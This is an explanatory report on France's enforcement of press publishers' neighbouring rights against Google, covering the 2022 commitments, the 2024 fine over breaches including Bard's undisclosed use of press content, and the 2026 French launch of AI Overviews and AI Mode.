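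In its first draft, Google (2021) wrote that its offer was not an admission that it had broken competition law or the law on the neighbouring right. The Autorité de la concurrence took comments on the draft from 15 December to 31 January, according to a French paper for the OECD. The complainants, trade associations, publishers and news agencies all replied. Google rewrote its offer several times after a hearing in April 2022 and submitted the final text on 9 May. The Autorité's *Décision 22-D-13 du 21 juin 2022 relative à des pratiques* (2022) accepted that text and closed the case that SEPM, the Alliance and AFP had opened in 2019. The commitments became binding on 27 July 2022, when Google received formal notice of the decision, which nobody appealed.

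Google thus avoided a finding of abuse, and the Autorité never ruled finally on its three theories. The publishers gained a way to fix a price when talks fail and an independent firm to check on Google, neither of which the 2019 law or the 2020 order had given them. Because Google wrote the commitments itself, it could not later plead that they were too hard to carry out, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 24-D-03 of 15 March 2024 regarding compliance with the commitments* (2024), which fined Google 250 million euros for breaking four of the seven.

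### Which publishers, content and services

Google's draft covered only online publications and agencies recognised by a French joint commission, the CPPAP. The final text covers every publisher under Article L. 218-1 of the intellectual property code, whether or not it is certified for political and general news. This settled one of the main disputes of 2020. The final text also expressly covers agencies' content in other companies' publications, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *The Autorité accepts Google's commitments to create a framework for negotiating* (2022). An association such as the Alliance or a collecting society such as DVP can negotiate for its members.

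For publishers, protected content means "texts, photos and videos incorporated in their Press Publications". For agencies, it means the texts, photographs and videos they offer directly to the public, plus those that publishers reproduce "in an identical manner". AFP can therefore claim payment for a report that a newspaper runs unchanged, but a rewritten report seems to fall outside the definition. The law's exceptions for hyperlinks, isolated words and very short extracts also apply. The commitments therefore don't settle how much text Google may show without a licence, which the Paris Court of Appeal also left open in 2020.

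Google must negotiate over protected content on its "products and services", which aren't limited to the search engine. The Autorité's English texts differ on which uses of that content the duty covers. The 2022 announcement refers to "any reproduction" of protected content on Google's services, and the 2024 decision refers to its "display". Only the French text is authentic, but the difference could matter for a service that uses articles without showing them.

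Unless the publisher asks otherwise, the talks exclude Showcase and any product that does not exist on the date of the publisher's complete request. This protects publishers from a repeat of the 2020 Showcase talks. If a publisher does want to discuss a new service, Google must still negotiate existing uses independently and price them separately.

Whether a service counts as new or existing depends on the date of each publisher's request. If Google launched a service in 2024, a publisher that had applied in 2023 would have to ask for it to be included, while the ordinary talks would cover it for a publisher that applied in 2025. The commitments can therefore cover new services. It is less clear when a new feature of Google Search becomes a separate service, which matters for AI summaries.

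### The seven commitments

Google undertook to:

1. negotiate payment in good faith with any publisher, agency or representative body that asks, on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and update the amount by 1 February each year;
2. supply a basic set of data within 10 working days of a complete request, or 15 where an association or collecting society negotiates, and answer further questions within 15 working days;
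3. keep displaying the content in the way the publisher has chosen, during the talks and any arbitration;
4. make an offer within three months of receiving a complete request, and let arbitrators set the payment if the two sides cannot agree;
5. make sure that neither the talks nor their outcome affect the indexing, ranking or display of protected content;
6. make sure that the talks do not affect its other business with publishers and agencies;
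7. let publishers and agencies that already had a deal or an offer before the decision start again under the new rules, without penalty.

Much of this repeats the 2020 order, including the requirement for transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. The commitments do not define those terms in detail. The Autorité later held that their meaning follows from the commitments' aim of correcting the imbalance of power between Google and the press. As in 2020, Google must make an actual offer, but the offer may be zero.

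Google must tell each publisher how often its content appears in Google Search, Google News and Discover, and how often users click on it. It must also disclose its direct and indirect revenue from press content in France, and its earnings as an intermediary selling advertising on the publisher's own site. Google's draft commitments included a separate figure for the part of those earnings that came from readers sent to the site by its search engine.

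Google's *Annexe 1 aux Engagements* (2024), a later version of the list, requires a separate report for each eligible domain or subdomain, so a group with several titles can see what each contributes. But the most sensitive figures, such as Google's total French revenue from search advertising, go only to the monitoring trustee and its experts. Each publisher's share depends on that total, and publishers must rely on the trustee and its experts to check it.

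The basic data cover only three services, although the duty to negotiate is wider. In *Mesures correctives* (2024), the remedies it proposed when it settled the later case, Google promised that both the data and its calculation of payments would also cover other services that might display protected content.

**Arbitration.** If the three months pass without a deal, either side can ask a panel of arbitrators to set the payment under the criteria in Article L. 218-4. A publisher can require Google to pay the arbitrators' fees, including those for an appeal.

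Under Google's draft of December 2021, each side would name one arbitrator, and those two would choose a president. All three would need at least ten years' experience of negotiating copyright and other intellectual property licences. They would sit in Paris under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce and decide within six months. Either side could then appeal within 30 days to a new panel, which could examine the facts and the law afresh.

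The draft also had terms that would make arbitration less attractive to a small publisher. The publisher would have to pay its own lawyers. The award would be confidential, so other publishers could not use it as a benchmark. Google would not have to take a licence at the arbitrators' price, but if it made an offer, it could not offer less.

Nobody had used arbitration by the time the Autorité reviewed the commitments in its March 2024 decision, although by August 2023 six publishers or groups had reached the end of their three months without an agreement. Some of them may have continued negotiating.

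**Ranking and display.** Google's commitment on ranking keeps the Paris Court of Appeal's proviso that improvements to Google's services must not harm the rightsholders in the talks, but it covers only harm that arises "because of or in connection with those negotiations". Google clearly may not demote a newspaper because it has asked for money. But if Google redesigned its results page and all news sites lost visitors, including those not negotiating with Google, a publisher would have trouble showing that its loss was connected to the negotiations.

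Under the final commitments, Google must negotiate payment for existing uses independently of any other commercial agreement with publishers and agencies, whether or not they are in talks with Google. The draft protected only publishers that were in talks. The change should prevent bundled offers like those Google made for Showcase in 2020. The Autorité relied on the same commitment in 2024, in its first findings on an AI service.

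### The monitoring trustee

The commitments provide for an independent trustee, which the Autorité de la concurrence had declined to impose in 2020. The authority approved the consultancy Accuracy for the role on 7 October 2022, ten weeks after the commitments took effect, and announced the choice in *Droits Voisins* (2022).

Under the commitments, Google pays the trustee, but the fee must not compromise the trustee's work or independence. In the draft procedure, Google would nominate three candidates. The Autorité could reject them all, and if a second round also failed, it could choose a trustee itself. The draft also barred the trustee from doing any other work for Google during its mandate and for a year afterwards.

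Accuracy holds monthly meetings with Google, speaks to publishers and agencies, and sends the Autorité a monthly summary of these exchanges and a quarterly compliance report. It can hire experts, and in April 2023 it sent the Autorité two reports prepared with their help, one on the meaning of protected content and the other on Google's business model and its method of calculating payments.

The trustee can also resolve some disputes. It gives opinions on

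- whether a publisher or agency qualifies,
- whether a website contains protected content,
- whether a request for more data is relevant and technically feasible,
- how Google should pass on the data.

These opinions bind Google but not the publishers. If Google decides that a cookery site contains no journalism and the trustee disagrees, Google has to negotiate. If the trustee agrees with Google, the site's publisher can still go to court. The trustee does not set prices; the parties or the arbitrators do that. The Autorité can disagree with the trustee about whether Google has complied.

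### How a negotiation would run

Suppose a gardening magazine with one website applies to Google on Monday 4 September 2023. It is not certified for political and general news, so Google would have refused to pay it in 2020. To complete its request, the magazine fills in an online form, signs a confidentiality agreement and supplies basic information. Google's *Annexe 2* (2026) lists the information currently required, which includes the type of organisation, its contact details and the addresses of its websites.

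Google has until 18 September to send the data. The magazine finds that the data do not show how much its photographs contribute, and on 20 September it asks for more. Google must reply by 11 October. If Google objects that the request is irrelevant or impossible to meet, the trustee gives an opinion, and the 15 working days run from then. Meanwhile, Google must keep showing the magazine's extracts and photographs according to the magazine's chosen settings.

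Google's offer is due by 4 December. It should cover the services that existed on 4 September and should not depend on the magazine joining Showcase or buying anything else from Google. If the magazine accepts, Google must propose a new amount by 1 February each year, based on its use of the content and its revenue in the previous year. The offer must also provide for any balancing payment due at the end of the contract.

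If the magazine refuses, it can ask for arbitration. Under the timetable in Google's draft, it would have until 4 February 2024 to do so, and the panel would then have six months. The magazine might wait until August 2024 for a price, eleven months after its request, and longer if either side appealed. That is slow for a small business, but publishers that had been seeking payment since October 2019 previously had no end date.

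### The licence deals

Google kept signing licences while it discussed the commitments with the Autorité. It signed the AFP contract a few weeks before the first draft of the commitments. In March 2022 it reached a new agreement with the Alliance, after the framework of January 2021 had stalled. Pierre Louette, then the Alliance's president, said in the press release, APIG (2022), that the agreement created a lasting new category of revenue for publishers. Missoffe, the head of Google France, said it gave substance to the company's commitment to publishers and agencies.

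There are no public figures for what the Alliance's members receive under the 2022 agreement. The sums in the 2021 framework are a poor guide because the parties renegotiated after the Autorité's decision of July 2021.

The Alliance reached its agreement three months before the Autorité accepted the commitments. Its members could therefore use the seventh commitment to ask for a new negotiation, and the old payments would continue until the members changed or ended their contracts. Publishers that had turned down an offer had the same right. Yet the trustee recorded no such request until its fourth quarterly report, in October 2023. Publishers may have been satisfied with their deals, or they may have doubted that a second negotiation would bring more.

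The new procedure mainly attracted publishers from outside those earlier deals. By 18 August 2023, 38 publishers and other bodies had applied to Google on behalf of 86 web domains, and 23 of them had received an offer. Seven had signed a standard contract that Google calls Extended News Preview. They included the online media company Konbini, the technology publisher Humanoid and the publisher of the crime magazine *Le Nouveau Détective*. In November 2022 Google had introduced a system to automate the requests, offers and signatures, which suited a large number of small licences better than the individual negotiations of 2020.

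### Term and renewal

The commitments last five years from 27 July 2022, so the first term ends on 27 July 2027. The Autorité can renew them once for another five years, until July 2032, but it must give reasons. *French Google case sets example on how commitments can catch new AI* (Ferrari, 2026) reported that the review will take place in 2027. If the Autorité let the commitments lapse, publishers would keep their rights under the 2019 law, but Google would no longer be bound by the deadlines, the trustee or the arbitration procedure.

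Google and the trustee review the lists of required information every year, and new versions took effect on 31 March 2026. Google's draft commitments allowed the company to ask the Autorité at any time to revise the commitments or end them early, for example because of new legislation or changes in its own products.

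## 2023 to 2024: the fine of 250 million euros and the first findings on an AI service

On 20 July 2023, when the commitments had been binding for almost a year, the Autorité opened an inquiry on its own initiative into whether Google was keeping them. Its investigators sent Google their report on 13 October, and Google agreed in December not to contest the breaches. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 24-D-03* (2024), issued on 15 March, fined Google 250 million euros for breaking the first, second, fourth and sixth commitments, as well as a separate promise to cooperate with the monitoring trustee. The investigators had also alleged a breach of the third commitment, on the display of articles during talks, but the Autorité's board left it out of the ruling.

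Most of the decision concerns payment for extracts in ordinary search results. A few pages deal with Bard, a chatbot that Google launched in France a week before the inquiry began and renamed Gemini in February 2024.

### How Google calculated its offers

Google did not price each publisher's content separately. It calculated one sum for all eligible French publications and then divided it among them:

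1. It took a sample of 1 per cent of French search traffic and split the advertising revenue of each results page equally among the unpaid results. If a page earned 1 euro and three of its ten results came from eligible press sites, 30 cents counted as press revenue.
2. It applied a percentage to the total. The public version of the decision hides the figure, but Google defended it by pointing to rates of 1 to 10 per cent for other kinds of copyright and neighbouring rights.
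3. It added amounts for Discover and Google News. It estimated the first from countries where Discover already carried advertising, and derived the second from the first.
4. It added a lump sum for indirect revenue, set as a percentage of the other amounts.
5. It divided the result according to each site's share of visits from search engines, as estimated by the audience-measurement service SimilarWeb, and paid a supplement to certain certified titles.

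The first commitment called for transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and the Autorité found that this method failed on all three counts.

Publishers could not check the calculation. Google had promised the trustee that every offer would come with a note explaining its method, but the publisher of the news site *Atlantico* waited more than three months for one. The publisher of *Le Nouveau Détective* received its note more than four months after signing its contract, and Humanoid never received one. The note was of limited use, because Google told a publisher its own SimilarWeb traffic but not the total it had been divided by. When the investigators worked back to that total from several offers based on the same method and year, they got different numbers.

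The criteria were not objective because Google had left out some services without giving a reason. Google Maps, Google Finance and Google Trends also displayed press content, and some users went from an article to YouTube, where Google could earn money from them.

The Autorité based its finding of discrimination partly on Google's equal split of revenue within each results page. A result at the top attracts far more clicks than one at the bottom, but Google credited both with the same amount. Google replied that weighting results by position would sharply reduce the total, since press results often appear low on the page. The Autorité accepted that it could not object to a different method that treated all publishers more favourably. It objected more strongly to the SimilarWeb figures, which measure how many people visit a site rather than how much Google uses its articles.

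Google also paid nothing to any publication whose share came to less than 100 euros. It argued that the commitments allowed an offer of zero, but the Autorité answered that they did so only where a publisher wanted to grant a free licence or where the law's own criteria justified no payment. It found the threshold discriminatory because every publisher below it arbitrarily received nothing. The Autorité more or less conceded that the sums were tiny, and few publishers are likely to have negotiated over them.

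### Indirect revenue and headlines

Far more money depended on indirect revenue. In 2020 the Paris Court of Appeal wrote that Google benefited from press content through advertising and "above all" through the users and data it attracts. The Autorité took this to mean that indirect revenue was the larger part, but it was only a marginal part of Google's offers. The lump sum for all publishers came to less than 1 per cent of Google's French search advertising revenue in 2022.

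Google maintained that it had no evidence that press content caused any of this revenue, and that it was offering a lump sum only because the 2021 decision obliged it to. The Autorité cited Google's own data, in which sessions where a user also opened Google News or Discover earned at least 50 per cent more on average than search-only sessions. This does not prove causation, since people who use several Google services may be heavier users. But Google had promised in the commitments to respect the earlier rulings, so it could no longer argue that indirect revenue did not count. The Autorité did not say what the right amount would have been.

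Google also excluded results that showed only a headline, which made up about 20 to 30 per cent of results in Google News in September 2022. It still assumed that no headline was protected, although the Court of Appeal had criticised it for applying blanket rules to all publishers. The Autorité wanted Google to assess headlines case by case, and suggested a minimum number of characters as a possible test.

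Most of the new contracts also either lacked a proper clause for updating payments each year or had one that covered only the Google Search component. This was another breach of the first commitment.

From these findings, the Autorité concluded that Google had breached the fourth commitment as well as the first, because the fourth required an offer that met the first's conditions. Google had made its offers within the required three months, and the trustee was satisfied, but the offers were based on a defective method.

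### The missing data and the dispute with the trustee

Google broke the second commitment by supplying incomplete data. It had no separate reports for publications hosted on part of a larger site, such as the sailing magazine *Voiles et Voiliers* on the *Ouest-France* domain. It still had not delivered these reports by October 2023.

The data on searches that users make after seeing press content had a more serious gap. Google had agreed to disclose its advertising revenue from the next six searches in the same visit, but it disclosed only the share it thought press content had caused. Publishers therefore lacked the figures they needed to dispute Google's estimate of indirect revenue. Much of the other data was hard for publishers to use in a negotiation because Google did not use it to calculate its offers.

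Google's duty to cooperate with the trustee, Accuracy, appears in an annex to its seven numbered commitments. Accuracy had trouble from the beginning. Google launched its automated system for offers and contracts without telling Accuracy, which heard of it by chance during a monthly call almost three weeks later. Google took 43 days on average to pay invoices that were due on receipt. It refused to share the experts' report on protected content with publishers it considered ineligible, although they had the most use for it. Accuracy could not check the commitments on display and ranking until April 2023, because Google had not set up a procedure for doing so. The Autorité ruled that it will treat a commitment as broken if Google's failure to provide evidence prevents a check.

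Google also pressed Accuracy to tell it about any suspected breach before reporting to the Autorité. Google had some basis for this, since the commitments require the trustee to raise any doubts with Google promptly. The Autorité thought Google was trying to gain time to change its conduct before the investigators found out.

Accuracy was more lenient than the Autorité. By July 2023 it considered Google's criteria sufficiently objective, and in October it concluded that Google was keeping its payment talks separate from its other dealings with publishers, as the sixth commitment requires. The Autorité nevertheless found a breach of that commitment because of Bard.

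### What Bard did with press content

Bard, which answered users' questions in conversation, was separate from Google's search engine but relied on it. Google told the investigators that Bard operated in five stages, and the Autorité found that Google had used press content in three of them.

Bard ran on PaLM 2, a language model that Google had trained on large collections of text. Google acknowledged that some of this text came from the websites of publishers and news agencies. When the investigators asked whether any of it was French, Google did not say. The Autorité found that Google had continued to use publishers' and news agencies' content for training until at least February 2023, about seven months after the commitments took effect.

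Bard answered users' questions through grounding, which meant sending a query to Google Search and basing the answer on the results. Google explained that a language model is a statistical system that does not "know" facts, so it needs a source for them. Grounding uses newspaper articles each time someone asks about the news, whereas training uses them once, before the service exists.

**Display.** Bard then wrote an answer and showed it to the user. Google said that a filter, the "recitation checker", deleted any draft containing recognisable content from press sites. But the Alliance supplied screenshots of Bard summarising the day's news and reproducing headlines. The investigators obtained similar summaries, and the sources Bard listed included French and foreign publishers. When they asked for an extract from an article, Bard produced a dated text with an invented title.

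Some of this evidence is weak, because chatbots can be wrong about their own sources and can make up quotations. But Google itself had described how grounding works, so the finding that Bard used press content does not depend on Bard's answers. It is much less clear how much of an article's wording reached the user, and the Autorité did not rule on how well the filter worked.

### The failure to tell publishers

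Google told neither publishers nor the Autorité about these uses. The collecting society DVP could not find out whether Bard used its members' articles, though it thought this likely. The Alliance was convinced that Google had trained Bard on its members' sites, but its only evidence was its own tests. Konbini, which had signed a licence with Google, said Bard had never come up in their discussions.

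The Autorité held that Google had broken the duty of transparency in the first commitment, because its failure to inform publishers and agencies prevented them from knowing exactly how and when it used their content to train and run a new service. The Autorité added that Google had been collecting press content for PaLM 2 while the two were discussing the commitments, and had not told the Autorité. It treated that omission as aggravating context, but based the breach on the failure to inform the press.

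The first commitment concerns payment for protected content, and the Autorité reached its finding without deciding whether Bard used any. Its reasoning seems to be that publishers cannot ask for payment, and nobody can decide whether they are owed it, unless they know about the use. Google might have replied that it had no duty to report uses the law does not cover, but it did not contest the point because it had agreed to settle.

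### The missing opt-out

The breach of the sixth commitment concerned publishers that wanted to keep their articles out of Bard. Before 28 September 2023, Google gave them no way to do so without leaving its other services. Humanoid told the investigators that a publisher could put an instruction in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may visit, or add a tag that keeps a page out of Google's index. Either step also removed the page from Google Search, and no instruction distinguished between search results and AI.

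A week before Bard's French launch, Google vice-president Danielle Romain acknowledged that the company's controls predated the new uses of AI (Romain (2023), in *A principled approach to evolving choice and control for web content*).

In August 2023, a publisher negotiating with Google over payment for its extracts could block Google's crawler to keep its articles out of Bard, but the extracts would then also disappear from Search, Discover and Google News, where it wanted to be paid for their use. Otherwise, Google could use its articles in Bard for free. The Autorité de la concurrence held that Google had in this way linked the payment talks to another service's use of press content, which the sixth commitment forbids. Publishers had faced a similar choice in 2019, when they could refuse Google a free licence only by giving up their previews.

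### Google-Extended and its limits

Google's solution was Google-Extended, a setting that site owners can add to robots.txt. Romain (2023) presented it in *An update on web publisher controls* as a way for publishers to decide whether their sites help improve Bard and Vertex AI, Google's service for businesses that build on its models. Google told the investigators that it would not use content from a site with this setting for training or grounding, and that the site would stay in Google Search. Google later clarified that the setting does not affect ranking either, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation*.

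Opting out through Google-Extended affects only future training. Google said it could not remove a site's content from PaLM 2 because the model holds no copy of its training data. Even a publisher that opted out on the first day could not undo training that had already taken place without its knowledge.

The investigators also doubted whether the setting worked. On 10 October 2023, twelve days after the setting launched, they asked Bard for the main news on TF1, a broadcaster whose two sites had adopted it. Bard gave a detailed answer and attributed it to those sites. This was a single early test that relied partly on Bard's account of its own sources. The Autorité said only that the result suggested Bard was still using the sites' content for grounding, but it still called the opt-out unsatisfactory at the date of the investigators' report.

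The third limit is the range of products covered. Google-Extended applied to Bard and Vertex AI, and Romain's announcement did not mention AI features in Google Search, although Google was then testing one, the Search Generative Experience, in some countries. TechPlugged's *Google Empowers Publishers* reported that publishers wanting to stay out of it still had to use the controls for Google's ordinary search crawler. Google later confirmed to the UK Parliament that Google-Extended covers training and grounding for the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, and that Search has its own controls, such as limits on the length of extracts. The remedy for Bard therefore gave publishers no separate way to refuse AI answers in the search engine.

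### The question the Autorité left open

The Autorité de la concurrence did not decide whether Google owed publishers anything for using their work in Bard. In *Related rights*, its announcement of the fine, it wrote that whether such use "qualifies for protection under related rights regulations has not yet been settled". "Related rights" is another term for neighbouring rights.

The Autorité also left open whether Bard used "protected content" as the commitments define it. The two questions overlap but differ, because the commitments define the term in their own words, for example on agency reports that newspapers reproduce unchanged. MediaLaws' *Google vs Publishers*, a legal commentary, likewise stresses that the Autorité examined Bard only to a limited extent and did not establish an infringement of publishers' rights.

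The Autorité could therefore require Google to tell publishers about Bard and let them refuse it separately, but it had no finding to support an order to pay. It did not distinguish between training, grounding and display on this point, although the arguments for protecting articles might well differ for each. Training involves copying whole articles that the user may never see, while an answer on the screen may contain little more than facts.

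### The settlement and the remedies

French law lets a company that does not contest the facts ask for a settlement. The head of the Autorité de la concurrence's investigation service proposes a minimum and a maximum fine, and if the company accepts, the board sets the final amount within that range. The company gives up contesting the allegations in return for a more predictable fine. The four Google companies signed a settlement on 22 December 2023 "without acknowledging their culpability", according to the official translation of the Autorité's *Decision 24-D-03* (2024).

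The fine was half that of 2021 and less than 1 per cent of the legal maximum, which was 26.86 billion euros, a tenth of Alphabet's worldwide turnover in 2022. The Autorité considered the breaches serious because Google had proposed the commitments itself, had broken them from the first day and was still breaking them when the investigators reported. It did not publish the range for the fine or say how much of the amount was due to Bard.

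Google also offered remedies. The most valuable to publishers was probably a new calculation of indirect revenue, which would make the total roughly equal to or greater than direct revenue from Google Search. It also promised to drop the 100-euro threshold, replace the SimilarWeb estimates with its own records of how often it displayed each publisher's content, and provide data for individual sections of a site. A French-speaking employee in Paris would deal with the trustee, and Google would pay the trustee's invoices on time.

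For Bard, Google promised publishers and agencies a written summary of how it used press content in training, grounding and display. It would also explain how to opt out and what the effects and limits were, and state that opting out would not affect payment talks. Google added that this information did not settle whether Bard used protected content. It did not offer to pay for Bard's use of press content.

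The remedies for headlines fell short of what the Autorité asked for. Google agreed to report how often it showed a headline alone, but would still leave those results out of its calculation. The Autorité took note of all the remedies without making them part of the commitments. It warned that Google could face another fine if it did not fully comply with the commitments, even if it carried out every remedy.

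Google publicly called the fine "disproportionate", although it had accepted a range of fines that included this amount, and said it wanted to "move on" and work constructively with French publishers. Benoît Cœuré, the Autorité's president, said Google had made "serious errors", including in the way it introduced its AI technology in France (Hirst (2024), in *Google made 'serious errors' when implementing French antitrust commitments, Coeuré says*). Google also asked for more clarity about which media qualify for payment, since in its view the answer had kept changing, according to UPP's *Neighbouring rights Google fined*. Google's point had some substance because the commitments had extended payment well beyond certified news titles.

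### What a settled case is worth as precedent

The decision establishes that Google broke its commitments between July 2022 and October 2023. It has less authority as a statement of the law, because Google did not contest the breaches. The Autorité wrote that it would therefore merely describe them, and nobody argued against its reasoning on Bard. Some of that reasoning is thin. For example, the Autorité did not explain why it dated the breach of the sixth commitment from 27 July 2022, almost a year before Bard reached France.

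A later board or court is free to reach a different view, and Google did not concede the legal points by settling. The earlier rulings bind Google more firmly because it promised in its commitments to respect the 2020 order, the Court of Appeal's judgment and the 2021 decision. The Autorité could therefore hold Google to their findings on indirect revenue. The commitments do not mention the 2024 decision, which came later.

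The decision still carries weight as part of the Autorité's own practice, which its board regularly cites when interpreting commitments. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Google and the French Neighbouring Rights Saga* (2024) describes it as showing how flexibly the Autorité can apply its analysis to a recent development. The commitments do not mention AI, but the Autorité applied them to a service that Google launched a year after they took effect. A publisher in a later case can cite the decision to argue that Google must tell the press when an AI service uses its content, and that Google may not make publishers give up their place in Search to refuse that use. Google would also find it hard to argue that it had no warning, because the Autorité said it would watch whether Google again failed to inform publishers, in Gemini or any other AI service, and whether its opt-outs worked.

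## 2024 to July 2026: how Google's AI summaries reached France

When the Autorité fined Google in March 2024, the AI answers in Google's search engine were still a trial called the Search Generative Experience. Google launched them in the United States that May as AI Overviews. An AI Overview is a short text above the ordinary links, written by Google's AI model Gemini in response to a search. In March 2025, Google began testing AI Mode, a conversational version in which users can ask follow-up questions. Both reached France on 22 July 2026, as Lellouche (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews*.

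### How Google makes an AI summary

Unlike Bard, AI Overviews and AI Mode are part of the search engine itself and rely on its index and ranking systems. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) and a guide that Google publishes for website owners explain the main steps. Suppose a tenant in Lyon searches for "what does the new housing law change for tenants":

1. Before the search, Google's crawler has already copied newspaper articles about the law into the search index. Google also trains the models behind its AI features on pages its crawler can reach.
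2. Google's systems decide whether an AI answer would be useful and reliable enough. If not, the tenant sees only the ordinary results.
3. The model writes several related queries, such as "housing law rent cap" and "housing law start date", and Google runs them all at once. Google calls this "query fan-out". It needs no press text.
4. The ranking systems pick relevant pages from the index, perhaps an explainer in a national daily, an interview in a regional paper and a government page. Google considers only pages that could also appear in ordinary results with a snippet.
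5. The model processes information from these pages, which is the step known as grounding. Text from the two newspapers becomes part of its input, and this presumably involves another, temporary copy.
6. The model writes an answer, and Google shows it above the ordinary links. The tenant may now be reading the daily's explanation in different words.
7. Google attaches links to pages that support the answer. In May 2026 it announced that it would put more of them next to the text they support, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Adds More Links & Link Context To AI Search*.

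The user sees press material only in the finished answer and its links, but Google has already copied and processed much more of it. The model may also process articles that the answer doesn't link to.

Publishers can limit how much of a page the model receives with max-snippet, one of the tags Google asked French publishers to install in 2019. The tag now limits input to AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as the length of snippets, according to Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications*. Most sites set no limit in 2019, years before AI Overviews existed, and those that have kept that setting also have no limit on AI input.

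AI Mode works in much the same way but uses more advanced models, which can find more supporting pages. It also keeps track of the conversation, so if the tenant then asks "and for furnished flats?", Google searches again for how the housing law applies to furnished flats. Google expected AI Mode to answer far more queries than AI Overviews, often with different links.

Google wrote in 2025 that AI Overviews might not appear for current events and breaking stories, where up-to-the-minute accuracy is critical. It seems to have become less cautious since, at least in the United States. NewzDash, which tracks news sites' visibility, found Google's Top Stories carousels inside AI Overviews on searches for trending news, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*.

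### Why France waited

Google brought AI Overviews to Germany, Belgium, Ireland, Italy, Austria, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Switzerland on 26 March 2025. It extended AI Mode to over 40 more countries and territories that October, but France still had neither. In May 2026 a user who had lost AI Overviews while travelling in France asked why on Google's help forum, and a product expert there blamed "regional restrictions". PPC Land's *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap* (2026) describes the exchange and reports that Google had published no legal or technical reason for the delay.

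Missoffe, the head of Google France, came closest to explaining the delay when he told AFP in late July that there had been regulatory obstacles "which we think we have lifted", as La Télé's *Les quotidiens français attaquent Google sur les résumés IA en France* (2026) reported. EU law alone cannot have been the obstacle, because eight of the nine countries in the March 2025 launch are member states bound by the same copyright directive. The obstacle was more likely French law and its enforcement, especially the 2022 commitments. In a joint statement, *Déploiement d'AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026), the online publishers' association GESTE, Spiil and the CPA, which represents digital marketing firms, said the commitments had "very probably" delayed the launch by several months.

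The law and the commitments were no less strict by July 2026, but Google had changed its offer to publishers. Before the French launch, it wrote to them, offered a separate opt-out and said that AI summaries would count towards payment. Missoffe probably meant that Google now believed it had answered the Autorité's 2024 objections. No French court or regulator had ruled that it had, or decided whether the press publishers' right covers AI summaries.

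The opt-out came from a British case. In January 2026, during a consultation by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Google said it was exploring ways for sites to opt out of AI features in Search specifically (Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*). The CMA imposed a binding requirement on 3 June, and Google's new setting took effect on 17 June, at first only for British sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026).

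Google had considered a similar option earlier. A document from the US government's monopoly case against it lists six options for publisher control, including an opt-out from AI Overviews alone (Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Thought On Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* (2025)). If Google had adopted that option, French publishers might have had a separate opt-out much sooner, though the document does not prove that one was ready to build.

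### The Autorité's opinions on generative AI

The Autorité had also been studying the wider AI industry. In a non-binding opinion of June 2024, it treated AI developers' use of publishers' work mainly as a matter of intellectual property. It added that competition law could in principle apply where a powerful company exploited its trading partners, which left room for a case like the one over Bard.

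On 17 July 2026, five days before the French launch, the Autorité published opinion 26-A-05 on AI agents. According to PPC Land, the Autorité found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the global market, and warned of risks from default placement and access to data. Those concerns overlap with the publishers', since Google places its AI summaries at the top of the search page by default and draws on an index it already controls. But the opinion was more about competition between AI companies than payment for the press, and nothing connects its timing to the launch.

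Benoît Cœuré, the Autorité's president, said on 8 July that Google must pay under the neighbouring right for protected content that AI Overviews use, according to a statement by the Alliance that CEPIC published in English as *Google's AI services* (2026). He was speaking at a press conference about the order against Meta. His remark goes further than the 2024 decision on Bard, but it is not a ruling and does not settle which uses in an AI answer involve protected content. MLex's *Google under scrutiny by French antitrust watchdog over AI Overviews* reported that Cœuré told journalists the Autorité was looking at AI Overviews.

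### What publishers knew before 22 July

On 29 June, *Ouest-France* revealed that Google would launch AI Overviews that summer (Imperatrice, *Adieu les sites web*, 2026). Clubic's *Google va faire entrer son moteur de recherche dans l'ère d'AI Overviews* (2026) said the launch would come by 23 September. According to Senthor's *Google AI Overviews arrives in France in summer 2026* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells services to publishers, the news came from a letter in which Google promised publishers control over whether they appeared in the AI features and information about how often they did.

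Shopifreaks' *Google brings AI Overviews and AI Mode to France* (2026) dates Google's letter to early July, so Google may have written more than once. It also reports Google's further assurances that AI summaries would count towards payment under the neighbouring right and that publishers could stay out of them without losing their normal place in search results.

Google published instructions for the opt-out on 20 July. Two days later Elizabeth Reid, its vice-president for Search, announced on LinkedIn that both features were available in France that day, on computers, phones and the Google app. She said Google was giving website owners control over how their content appeared.

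CPA, GESTE and SPIIL complained that publishers had learned of the launch at the same time as the public. They had been in talks with Google in the preceding days, but Google had not told them the date. They had also asked how Google would use their content, how the opt-out would work and how it would affect their visibility, and found the answers inadequate. Google maintained that it had notified publishers and proposed a new payment model (Tyto's *AI Dispute Adds Heat to a Harsh Summer for the French Press* (2026)). Both accounts can be true, since publishers had known for about three weeks that AI summaries were coming that summer but had little time to compare terms or agree on a response before the service began.

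The timing of the launch caused some of the anger. A source close to the publishers told mind Media (2026) that launching in midsummer was almost a provocation towards the Autorité.

### The licence update and the revised payment method

Google already had neighbouring-rights agreements with about 450 French publishers. According to the Alliance, Google offered to update these agreements, and publishers' only alternative was to opt out. La Télé reported that the Alliance objected to Google launching the summaries before any proper negotiation. By offering an update, Google was in effect treating AI summaries as a further use of press content within Search rather than a new product that needed its own contract.

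On 12 August, the day after the Alliance announced its complaint, Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026) reported that Google said it had updated its payment method. Google had probably decided on the change before the launch rather than in response to the complaint, because it had already told publishers by then that AI summaries would count towards payment.

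The amounts and the formula are not public, but the remedies that the Autorité de la concurrence published in 2024 give some idea of how the calculation might work. If an additional service carries advertising, Google must count impressions of press content on it (the number of times the content appears) towards direct revenue, as it does for Search. It must also take account of indirect revenue. Google did not say at the French launch whether its AI answers there would carry advertisements. If they don't, any payment for AI summaries will depend more on indirect revenue, the part of the calculation on which Google and the publishers have always disagreed most.

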